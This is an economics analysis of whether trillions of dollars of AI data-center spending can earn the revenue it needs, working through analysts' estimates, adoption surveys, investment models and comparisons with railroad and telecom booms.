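Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.9% of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year at today's prices, and Briggs estimates 6.1%, or about $2 trillion. These are gains for the whole economy, and AI companies could receive much less or, in some circumstances, more. The estimates therefore don't show whether the spending will pay off, although they are often treated as though they do.

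Suppose an insurer spends $100 million a year on staff who process claims, and AI can do the same work for $40 million. The AI company's revenue is $40 million and the insurer saves $60 million. If other insurers buy the same AI, competition will push down premiums until most of the $60 million goes to policyholders. If the former claims staff find equally productive jobs, the economy gains $100 million of other output, minus the resources the AI uses. If competition among AI companies cuts the price from $40 million to $10 million, society is at least as well off, but the AI companies lose three quarters of their revenue.

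Both Covello and George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, expect something like this. In 2024 Covello said that cost savings "just get arbitraged away", because a company's competitors can buy the same technology. Lee is much more optimistic about AI, but in the podcast he asked whether the surplus would "vanish into consumers' pockets". Companies would still have to buy AI in that case, because otherwise they would have permanently higher costs than their rivals. Their customers would keep most of the benefit, and the AI companies would get only what competition with each other let them charge.

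eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reports that Briggs's team estimated AI would add $20 trillion to the American economy, of which $8 trillion would go to owners of capital. Fortune (2025) describes the $8 trillion as a present value, meaning what all the future income is worth today, with a plausible range of $5–19 trillion. Briggs concluded that the investment was not too large.

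Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is $7.6 trillion of worldwide investment from 2026 to 2031. If 58% of that is in the United States, as in Goldman's estimate for 2026, the American share is about $4.4 trillion, so Briggs's $8 trillion looks like enough. However, the $8 trillion goes to all owners of capital, including shareholders of the insurer in the example. Earning it for decades would also require replacing the chips every five or six years, so the $4.4 trillion is only part of the cost. The bottom of Briggs's range would leave very little margin for either problem.

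His colleagues Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared the same $8 trillion with the rise in the stock market value of AI companies and found that prices were running "well ahead of the macro impact", Fortune (2025) reported. Total investment can still be reasonable even if investors pay too much for shares in the companies doing it.

GDP can also rise without any benefit to customers, because investment itself counts as output. Acemoglu pointed out that a trillion dollars of investment in deepfakes would add a trillion dollars to GDP. Building a data center adds to GDP in the same way, even if nobody rents the chips. People who cite strong economic growth during the construction boom as evidence that AI is paying off are therefore partly counting the spending itself as a benefit.

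Revenue can also exceed the gain in GDP. If a company cancels $1 million of ordinary software and buys $1 million of AI that does the same job, AI revenue rises by $1 million but GDP doesn't. The bond manager PIMCO considered a case in which AI companies earn $1.2 trillion a year entirely by replacing workers, with no increase in output. In that case, labor's share of American national income would have to fall by four percentage points. So even a productivity gain as small as Acemoglu's doesn't rule out the companies earning their required revenue, but they would have to take it from other businesses or from workers.

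### Whether only new activity can repay the spending

Lee expects companies to spend $7–8 trillion, and said the existing profits that AI could capture, added up industry by industry, would "still fall short" of a sufficient payoff. He thinks AI would have to create "net new economic activity", as he believes the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions did.

The software industry is clearly too small to supply the revenue that AI investment requires. At 39 cents of annual revenue per dollar invested, $7.6 trillion of investment requires about $3 trillion a year. Goldman estimates that software makes up less than 0.5% of world GDP, or less than about $560 billion, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). Even if AI companies took over the entire software industry, they would have less than a fifth of the revenue they need. Covello's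 team estimates that self-driving cars and trucks could disrupt about $440 billion of existing American business. However, much of that money would have to pay for vehicles.

But Lee's sum covers profits and leaves out wages. Briggs puts labor's share of American output at 62%, or about $20 trillion a year, which is far larger than any industry's profits. A company that pays an AI provider instead of an employee creates AI revenue without taking another company's existing profit. If the employee finds other productive work, total output grows, which provides the new activity Lee is looking for. If not, the AI provider can still earn the revenue, but at the expense of the former employee's income.

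## From required revenue to users, workers and wages

Knowing the required revenue isn't enough to work out how many people have to use AI, because the answer also depends on what they pay. For subscriptions the relation is simple:

Required revenue = users × price per year

When AI does work that companies used to pay people for, the relation has three parts:

Required revenue = W × s × c

W is the total wages paid for a kind of work, s is the share of that work that AI does, and c is the share of the saved wages that goes to AI companies. Suppose AI does 20% of the work in a department with a payroll of $10 million. If AI companies receive half of the $2 million the employer saves, they earn $1 million.

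Very different levels of adoption can therefore produce the same revenue. *What if high-paid engineers spent $250K a year on AI tokens?* includes a scenario in which all 4.4 million American software engineers use AI heavily, at a total cost of $358 billion a year, or about $81,000 per engineer. Raising the same amount from consumers at $20 a month would take 1.5 billion subscribers.

### JPMorgan's $35 a month from every iPhone user

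JPMorgan calculated that its $650 billion a year was equivalent to an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The first figure divides the sum among roughly 1.56 billion people and the second among roughly 300 million. JPMorgan also put the sum at 0.58% of world GDP, which implies a GDP of about $112 trillion.

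The iPhone comparison's main omission is business customers. JPMorgan itself expected companies and institutions to pay most of the $650 billion out of productivity gains. If they paid three quarters of that sum, each iPhone user would owe less than $9 a month. The comparison also leaves out advertisers and everyone who owns another kind of phone.

On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, JPMorgan's $5 trillion of investment would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year, or $101 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which repeated the iPhone comparison in January 2026, thought even $35 a month was "a high bar".

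The calculations below use $650 billion as a low case, Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.5 trillion as a middle case and Bain's $6 trillion as a high case. The middle and high cases are closer than they look because Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is what data center owners must collect. If all of it came through model developers, the developers' customers would have to pay $5–6 trillion.

### Consumer subscriptions

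| Annual revenue | Subscribers needed at $20 a month | Monthly payment if everyone in the world paid |
|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | 2.7 billion | $7 |
| $3.5 trillion | 14.6 billion | $36 |
| $6 trillion | 25 billion | $63 |

The world has about eight billion people, so subscriptions at $20 can't produce the two larger totals. Even the smallest total would require a third of the world's people to subscribe.

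PIMCO reached a similar conclusion from the supply side. It estimated that the data centers could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year if each paid $20 a month. PIMCO reasoned that either more than half of the world's population would have to use models running in the United States, or much of the demand would have to come from software agents and other non-human users.

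Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers' surplus from generative AI, its value to them beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up 54% in a year. If sellers could charge each American exactly what AI was worth to them, they would collect another $172 billion a year, which is about a quarter of the low case and only 5% of the middle one. In practice they would collect much less, because a higher price would drive away the people who value AI least.

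Advertising can bring in money from people who won't subscribe. Google and Meta together earned about $490 billion from it in 2025. To reach $650 billion from advertising alone, AI companies would need an advertising business about a third larger than Google's and Meta's combined, and to reach $3.5 trillion they would need one about seven times as large. Consumers and advertisers could plausibly supply much of the revenue in the low case, but most of the revenue in the other two cases has to come from businesses.

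### Spending per knowledge worker

There is no standard count of knowledge workers, the people who work mainly with information. Assuming a round one billion worldwide makes the arithmetic easy:

| Annual revenue | Per knowledge worker | Compared with all software spending | Share of all IT spending | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | $650 | at least 1.2 times | 10% | 0.6% |
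| $3.5 trillion | $3,500 | at least 6 times | 55% | 3% |
| $6 trillion | $6,000 | at least 11 times | 94% | 5% |

The table uses Goldman's figure of under $560 billion a year for software and Gartner's forecast of just under $6.4 trillion for all information technology in 2026.

Large firms already spend roughly $1,000–3,500 per employee on software each year, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which took the range from a 2023 report. An extra $650 would be a noticeable but ordinary increase for them. An extra $3,500 would double the software bill of the heaviest spenders and more than quadruple that of the lightest. But most of the world's knowledge workers don't work for such firms. All software spending comes to less than $560 per person when spread over a billion people, so even an extra $650 each would more than double it.

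The low case fits within existing technology budgets if companies divert a tenth of them to AI. The middle case would take more than half, which isn't realistic. Companies would still need phones, laptops and networks, and part of the $6.4 trillion is spent on AI servers, so it can't also be the revenue that pays for them. Much of the rest is spent on services such as consulting and outsourced support. Diverting that money to AI largely means having AI do work that people are now paid to do.

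Fortune's commentary *The billion dollar justification* (2026) argued that AI could be disruptive just by replacing software, but that AI companies talk about replacing workers because software alone wouldn't justify trillion-dollar bets. Whatever the companies' motives, software sales are too small to cover even the low case.

### A share of the world's wages

Wages are a much larger source of money. The start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate all human labor, puts the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year and America's at around $18 trillion, according to In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*. The world figure is about 54% of world GDP, a normal share for labor, though Mechanize has an obvious reason to prefer a large number. Its figures must include more than basic pay, because *Modeling ghost GDP* gives 158.4 million American nonfarm workers and a mean wage of $67,920,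 which comes to only $10.8 trillion.

With W at $60 trillion, the formula gives the share of the world's paid work, measured by wages, that AI would have to do:

| Share of saved wages that AI companies receive | For $650 billion | For $3.5 trillion | For $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 29% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 58% | 100% |

The top row is a lower limit, because an employer who paid the AI company the whole wage would save nothing. In the bottom-right cell, AI would have to do all the paid work in the world to bring in $6 trillion. The share of saved wages that sellers receive matters as much as the revenue target. Sellers who receive half of the saved wages need less automation to bring in $6 trillion than sellers who receive a fifth need to bring in $3.5 trillion.

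McKinsey estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours, including physical work, but says that adoption may take decades. Acemoglu's estimates are much lower, at about 5% of tasks with a 27% saving on each. Applied to the world's wages, they imply savings of about $800 billion a year. AI companies would need to receive four fifths of those savings to earn $650 billion.

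McKinsey has also tried to value the work that AI can do more cheaply than people. Its October 2026 model compares labor costs with the cost of AI plus people to check its output, across 831 occupations. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), the model values selected tasks at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, or $1.67 trillion if AI costs 30% more.

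McKinsey didn't estimate how sellers and customers would divide this value. If the $2.52 trillion has to cover payments for AI, sellers couldn't earn $3.5 trillion from these tasks even if they took everything. If it is what customers have left after paying, as the comparison of costs suggests, sellers could earn more, because their revenue would come on top of it. A 30% rise in costs could then remove $850 billion only if customers were already paying at least $2.8 trillion. Either way, the figure is potential value. It assumes customers use AI wherever it is cheaper, and it leaves out the cost of training staff and reorganizing work. The drop of a third suggests that sellers can't fill a revenue gap simply by raising prices, since many tasks would then go back to people.

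The money doesn't all have to come from wages. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. A company that sells more because of AI can pay for it without dismissing anyone. But if AI companies received half of the extra output, world GDP would have to rise by about 6% to produce $3.5 trillion for them, and by 11% to produce $6 trillion.

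So the low case fits within existing budgets, while the other two cases require AI to do a large amount of paid work, create a large amount of new output, or both.

### 25 million jobs or 250 million

A much more alarming conversion circulated in October 2026. The headline of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) called replacing 250 million jobs "the only way to solve it". *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) equated $2.5 trillion of annual revenue with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each, and pointed out that the United States has only 159 million payroll jobs.

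But 250 million jobs at $100,000 each pay $25 trillion in total, ten times the $2.5 trillion in revenue. If AI companies received the full salary for each job, that revenue would equal the salaries of 25 million jobs.

The claim comes from Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, published in late September. Ivezic gives both numbers in the summary and explains that the choice between 25 and 250 million "depends on how much of AI's value they keep". The number is 250 million jobs if AI companies keep 10% of the salaries, 50 million if they keep 50%, and 25 million if they keep everything. Blake left out this condition, although it accounts for the whole tenfold difference.

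A share of 10% is possible if competition pushes prices down far enough. Employers would then pay $2.5 trillion to avoid $25 trillion of wages, and AI would be doing about 42% of the world's paid work. Anyone who uses the 250 million figure to argue that AI spending is absurd is therefore assuming that AI is both extremely useful and extremely cheap.

The comparison with 159 million American jobs is also misleading, because AI companies sell to the whole world. A salary of $100,000 is well above even the American mean of $67,920. At that mean, $2.5 trillion equals 37 million full salaries, or 10% of 370 million salaries. These figures don't necessarily mean that people lose their jobs. AI that did a tenth of the work of 250 million people would count as 25 million jobs here, even if all 250 million stayed employed and used the time for something else.

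Collins's summary also connects the claim to the $1.5 trillion that companies have already spent on AI infrastructure. At 39 cents of annual revenue per dollar invested, that spending requires only about $590 billion a year. A $2.5 trillion requirement corresponds to about $6.4 trillion of investment, most of which companies haven't made yet.

### Adoption in 2026

Surveys of how many businesses use AI give answers from about a quarter to more than two thirds:

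| Measure | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses, any use in the past two weeks, early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| American businesses with at least 250 employees, October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| American adults, weekly use | 55% | J.P. Morgan Asset Management |

The first two rows come from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3% in November 2025. Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys and broke the results down by business size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The Census figure for all businesses is low partly because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. Last winter 18% of firms used AI, but those firms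 employed 32% of workers, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

The surveys agree more on how little most firms use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reported that 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey said AI hadn't changed their employment in the past six months, while 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of organizations scaling up agents rose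 from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion of revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

Many people who use AI don't pay for it. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026 out of about 20 million users, according to *Demand and revenue gap*, an unsigned collection of company figures. Programming is one of the most established uses of AI, so the share of users who pay is probably lower for other uses.

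Customers now spend roughly $150 billion a year on AI. Even if all of it came from businesses, that would be $150 per knowledge worker, while the three cases require $650, $3,500 and $6,000. Wider adoption alone could close much of the gap to the low case. If the share of businesses using AI rose from a quarter to 100% and the new users spent as much as the existing ones, revenue would quadruple to about $600 billion. This estimate is optimistic because the largest firms are the most likely to use AI already. Reaching $3.5 trillion would still take almost six times as much spending per user.

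Executives' expectations for the next three years are also closer to the low case. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. If this happened worldwide, the extra output would be worth about $900 billion a year and the saved wages about $420 billion. AI companies could earn $650 billion by capturing half of the total, but even capturing all of it would not earn them $3.5 trillion. But the executives answered early in 2026, before AI revenue rose sharply, so they may well expect more now.

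Some companies already want more AI than they budgeted for. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, and that Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks because of the cost. Uber was spending at three times the planned rate. Reaching the larger revenue totals would take that kind of increase per user, but finance departments try to stop such increases.

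### Falling prices and the volume of work

Revenue from AI work is volume multiplied by price, so when the price halves, customers have to buy twice as much for revenue to stay the same. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If competition forced sellers to pass on the whole gain, each year prices would fall by two thirds and volume would have to triple to keep revenue level.

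Starting from $150 billion, this is how many times today's volume customers would have to buy in four years:

| Target revenue | Prices stay the same | Prices fall 30% a year | Prices fall by two thirds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | 4 | 18 | 350 |
| $3.5 trillion | 23 | 97 | 1,900 |
| $6 trillion | 40 | 170 | 3,200 |

Goldman forecasts 24 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026. That would be enough to reach $650 billion in revenue if the price per token fell by 30% a year, but enough to reach $3.5 trillion only if the price didn't fall at all. Van Nieuwerburgh's target is for 2032 and Bain's is for 2031, so there would be more time for both volume to grow and prices to fall.

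Growth in token volume of a hundredfold or more is less far-fetched for AI than similar growth would be for cars or electricity. An agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so volume can grow enormously without new customers. Sellers can also use efficiency gains to offer a better model at the old price. Companies that ration AI because of its cost, as Accenture did, would use more if it were cheaper.

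Revenue from replacing wages is limited because the amount of paid work is finite. Suppose AI does a task for $50 that used to cost $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price to $10. Sellers now collect 10% of the replaced wages instead of 50%, so AI has to do five times as much work to bring in the same revenue. To earn $6 trillion, sellers would need AI to do all of the world's paid work instead of a fifth of it. Any further revenue would have to come from things that nobody pays people to do today.

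## Whether the spending implies an expectation of transformative AI

Earning $3.5 trillion or $6 trillion a year from AI would take a great deal of automation, new output, or both. Those revenue figures follow from analysts' assumptions, and concluding from them that the companies building the data centers expect that much automation or new output requires three more premises.

### From required revenue to a belief

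A company's AI spending implies that it expects the required revenue only if it expects the project at least to pay for itself and shares the analyst's assumptions about margins, chip life and the required return. It must also expect the payoff to be revenue from AI rather than the survival of its existing business.

An analyst's assumptions can easily differ from the company's. At a 10% return and a six-year life, $100 billion of chips needs $46 billion of revenue a year with a 50% margin, but only $25 billion with the 93% margin implied by Goldman's running costs. If a company planned on 93% and an analyst assumed 50%, the analyst would overestimate the company's expected revenue by almost a factor of two.

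Protecting an existing business can also justify a lot of spending. Suppose a search company would lose $25 billion of cash a year if it fell behind in AI. It could spend $109 billion on chips to prevent that loss and still earn 10%, without expecting any new revenue.

A company may invest in a project that it doesn't expect to pay for itself. When companies compete for one market, each may invest as though it will win, so together they can spend more than the market could repay. A company may also spend less than its expectations of AI would justify, because it can't spend money it is unable to earn or raise. Attitudes to risk can raise or lower spending, since some managers fear missing the boom and others fear being blamed for a loss.

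### How much growth would count as transformative

Transformative AI would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, but testing whether the spending implies an expectation of it requires a specific growth threshold. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent average of 3%. A much lower threshold would be 6% a year, double the recent average.

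Six years of growth at the normal rate of 3% would raise world GDP from about $112 trillion to $134 trillion by 2032, while 6% would raise it to $159 trillion and 30% to $541 trillion. The required revenue would be a small share of world GDP even at 3% growth. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.5 trillion would be 2.6% of the 2032 total, and Bain's $6 trillion would be 4.5%.

How much growth a company must expect depends on how much of the benefit it thinks AI companies will keep. If all the revenue comes out of extra output, and growth would otherwise be 3%, the totals imply these growth rates from 2026 to 2032:

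| Share of the extra output that AI companies receive | World growth per year for $3.5 trillion | World growth per year for $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

A company that expects competition to leave AI sellers with a tenth of the benefit would therefore have to expect world growth to more than double. It wouldn't have to expect any extra growth if it expected to take its revenue from existing software budgets, or from wages without any rise in output. None of the growth rates in the table comes close to 30%.

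### Inferring a productivity boom from investment

The most careful attempt to infer managers' beliefs from their spending is *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), by Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns the required return, and then ask how productive AI must have become to justify current spending.

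The Wachters use the capital expenditures of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, then $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026 and 2027, the paper uses forecasts of $755 billion and $1.09 trillion. None of the companies had given an official figure for 2027, so the Wachters estimated it from contracts, leases and other commitments in company filings.

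The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

In this model, capital's share of output, α, is one third. Capital in the AI sector loses 25% of its value each year, which corresponds to a four-year life, and has to return 15%. Occasional booms multiply the AI sector's productivity, z. Companies want more capital when it is more productive, and the best amount rises in exact proportion to z. If they want 2.7 times as much capital as before, they must think productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

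To find the size of the boom, Wachter and Wachter assume that spending in 2022 only replaced capital that was wearing out. At 25% a year, $155 billion of replacement means a stock of $620 billion. If a boom multiplies productivity by b, companies expand the stock to b times its old size and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending over four years is:

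total spending = 620 × (0.25 + b − 1 + 0.75b)

The five companies' spending for 2024–2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives b = 2.69. The required return cancels out in this step, so it doesn't affect the factor of 2.7.

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the AI sector's output grows to 2.7 times its pre-boom level. The sector makes up about 3% of GDP before the boom, so this adds about 5% to GDP, or about 0.8 percentage points a year to American growth over seven years. Acemoglu estimates a far smaller gain, but Briggs expected a gain of 6.1% by 2034 without assuming anything like an industrial revolution.

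The paper's much larger figures come from further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI sector's share of GDP | Addition to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | 2.8 points |
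| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | 8.3 points |

Wachter and Wachter's transformative scenario would roughly double normal American growth, and their singularity scenario would more than quadruple it, though neither reaches 30% a year. They assumed the probabilities rather than inferring them from spending. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, and they point to wide disagreement among forecasters about when machines will match people. If they had chosen 25%, the moderate scenario would have a probability of 56% and the singularity 6%, and the spending data would fit just as well. The paper's 75% chance of a transformed economy therefore follows from the 50% assumption and isn't evidence of what investment implies.

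For the years after 2030, the evidence comes from the stock market instead. Dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of share prices in May 2026. If investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Dividing 7% by the 169% gain from each boom gives a 4% chance of a boom in any given year. This calculation treats the growth that investors expect from the whole market as growth in the AI sector, even though most companies in the index sell something else. With these later booms, the average gain in GDP by 2050 is about 30% starting from the moderate scenario and 231% starting from the singularity.

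### How much the result depends on the assumptions

In the model, each dollar of AI capital produces $1.20 of output a year, a figure found by adding the 15% return to the 25% depreciation and dividing the total by capital's one-third share of output. This calculation is very close to the general formula for required revenue, with capital's share in place of the margin. The extra $1.05 trillion of capital therefore has to produce about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year, or 5% of the model's GDP.

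The 5% is thus a required revenue expressed as a share of GDP, on the assumption that AI displaces no other output. It is sensitive to some of the choices behind it and surprisingly insensitive to others. The paper gives the boom size with longer-lived capital, and the other changes below follow from its formulas:

| Change to the calculation | Size of the boom | Addition to GDP without further booms |
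|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 5% |
| Equipment lasts five years and buildings 20 | 2.2 | 5% |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continues unchanged | 4.4 | 5% |
| Spending after 2026 left out | 2.0 | 3% |
| A 10% return, with half of output going to capital | 2.7 | 3% |
| Capital added up year by year, using actual and forecast spending | 3.5 | 8% |

The last change matters because the formula puts the whole expansion in the first year, while most of the actual spending comes in 2026 and 2027 and has had less time to wear out. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this makes their estimate of the boom too low.

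Two other choices affect what the percentages mean. The "AI sector" is everything the five companies produce with their capital, including Amazon's deliveries and Google's search results. In the model it already produced about $750 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so a share of 8% doesn't mean that 8% of GDP will come from AI. The companies also build and sell all over the world, but the paper divides their output by American GDP. $1.26 trillion is only about 1% of world GDP.

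Wachter and Wachter are clear that they measure the boom that managers believe in, and that managers can be wrong. They mention the fiber-optic networks that companies built in the late 1990s for customers who didn't come. They also consider the possibility that each company is investing as though it alone will survive, and repeat the calculation for each company:

| Company | Boom implied by its own spending |
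|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 |
| Meta | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 6.1 |

Even Amazon would have to believe that productivity had doubled, so the result doesn't come only from adding up several companies' hopes of winning the same market. But companies may also be spending to protect what they have. Alphabet would want more chips if it feared losing its search business, and the model would count that as a rise in productivity. Oracle's 6.1 mostly reflects its low capital spending in 2022, which was $5 billion.

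### How much investment full automation would justify

Epoch AI's GATE model works in the opposite direction. Users enter their beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and the model calculates how much the world should invest. They can compare that figure with what companies are spending.

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes a model with three connected parts. The first turns investment in chips, data centers and research into computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second turns computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third is a standard model of economic growth in which digital workers produce output alongside people and machines. Some of the output is reinvested in AI, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

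An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding too fast costs extra, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy. By default, though, the planner knows that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

Potlogea and Ho reported that, on these assumptions, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, American private investment in all buildings, equipment and software is less than 18% of GDP. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing forward the date when AI can do all their work is worth an enormous amount. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, noted that this investment comes before AI produces much value.

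Actual spending was about one sixtieth of that, since the five largest hyperscalers spent just over $400 billion in 2025. Even the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce projects nine companies will spend in 2027 would be only 1.3% of world GDP.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by using more cautious assumptions in the model. Assuming that AI developers receive only part of the value of their research barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced it to about 15% of world output, still more than ten times the forecast for 2027.

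Potlogea and Ho couldn't say which of many possible explanations for the result was right. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, assume that the future will resemble the past, or see something wrong with the model. Potlogea and Ho took the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but it could equally be evidence that investors don't expect full automation soon.

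That second reading is more persuasive as evidence against near-certainty than against a modest probability. If the hyperscalers were almost sure that AI would soon do all the world's work, spending 1% of world output would be very cautious, even given their borrowing limits. A company that gave full automation a 10% chance might behave much as they do now. It would also receive only part of the benefit, while GATE's planner counts the benefit to everyone.

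The size of the gap is also weak evidence. With its default settings, GATE predicted world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions.

### Many beliefs fit the same spending

Suppose one company is certain that AI will bring the industry $3.5 trillion a year. Another thinks there is a 10% chance of $20 trillion, which would take transformative AI, and a 90% chance of $1.7 trillion. Its average is 0.1 × $20 trillion + 0.9 × $1.7 trillion, or $3.53 trillion. If both companies decide how much to invest based only on average revenue, they will invest almost the same amount, although only the second thinks transformative AI is a real possibility.

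Spending can therefore reveal an expected value at most. Finding the probability of the $20 trillion outcome would also require knowing what the company expects otherwise:

| Revenue if AI isn't transformative | Probability of $20 trillion that gives an average of $3.5 trillion |
|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion | 0% |
| $3 trillion | 3% |
| $1.7 trillion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 13% |
| Nothing | 17.5% |

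The probability needed also depends on the size of the large payoff. If that payoff is $50 trillion instead of $20 trillion, and the alternative is $1.7 trillion, a probability below 4% is enough to bring the average to $3.5 trillion. That average would give investors a 10% return. Companies that expect a higher return could assign the large payoff a higher probability.

The same problem affects the factor of 2.7 that Wachter and Wachter calculated. They assume that the boom has already happened. But their model also allows companies to invest because a boom might happen next year, and a small chance of a large boom justifies as much capital as a certain boom of 2.7. Their equation for the best amount of capital gives these combinations:

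| Size of the possible boom | Probability that justifies 2.7 times as much capital |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 100% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 5% |

In the singularity scenario, productivity rises about 20-fold in total. Companies that were certain of a moderate boom and companies that gave the singularity a 15% chance would both want 2.7 times as much capital as before, so the investment data can't show which belief they held.

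Investors may also value a payoff less if it comes only when everyone is rich. Wachter and Wachter calculated that, for moderately risk-averse investors in an economy where the AI sector has become almost everything, the extra return that shareholders demand over a safe investment rises from 0.4% to 3.5%. A company betting on transformative AI would therefore need a somewhat larger chance of success, or a larger payoff, than the simple averages suggest.

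The argument works only if the data centers can earn the larger sum. Van Nieuwerburgh's 188 gigawatts would need about $106 billion of revenue per gigawatt to bring in $20 trillion, nearly five times what Morgan Stanley assumes for renting out GPUs today. That could happen if each chip did far more valuable work and chips were scarce. If companies could quickly build more capacity, competition would probably bring the price down, and much of the $20 trillion would go to data centers that don't exist yet.

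### Why the spending says little about later decades

About two thirds of AI capital spending goes into equipment that has to pay for itself in around six years. Chips bought in 2026 will mostly have stopped generating revenue by 2032 or 2033. A company that was certain AI would transform the economy in 2045 would have no reason to buy extra chips now, because they would wear out long before then. It could therefore spend the same amount on chips as a company that never expected transformative AI.

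The spending is therefore evidence of beliefs about only the next six or seven years, which is also why Wachter and Wachter had to turn to the stock market for the years after 2030. At their annual depreciation rate of 25%, less than a fifth of the capital in place at the end of 2027 would be left six years later.

Buildings and power equipment last longer, but on Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions they account for only 7.5 of the 39 cents that each dollar invested must earn every year. Some contracts run for decades. Alphabet signed a $9.9 billion agreement in January 2026 to buy power from 2027 to 2047, according to the filings that Wachter and Wachter collected. The agreement is worth about 5% of what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026, and the electricity would also be useful for ordinary cloud computing.

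A company might still buy chips now for a distant payoff if the chips gave it something that outlasted them. Research done on today's chips could lead to better models in the 2030s, and customers who start using a company's AI may stay with it. The horizon argument is weaker for chips a company uses for research than for chips it rents out by the hour, because rental customers keep whatever they learn.

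### Railroads and telecoms

American companies have invested on nearly this scale before. Van Nieuwerburgh compared the AI buildout with earlier booms in two drafts of his paper, and EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reported the later figures for railroads and telecoms:

| Investment boom | Share of American GDP per year, March 2026 draft | Share of American GDP per year, September 2026 draft |
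|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | – |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) |

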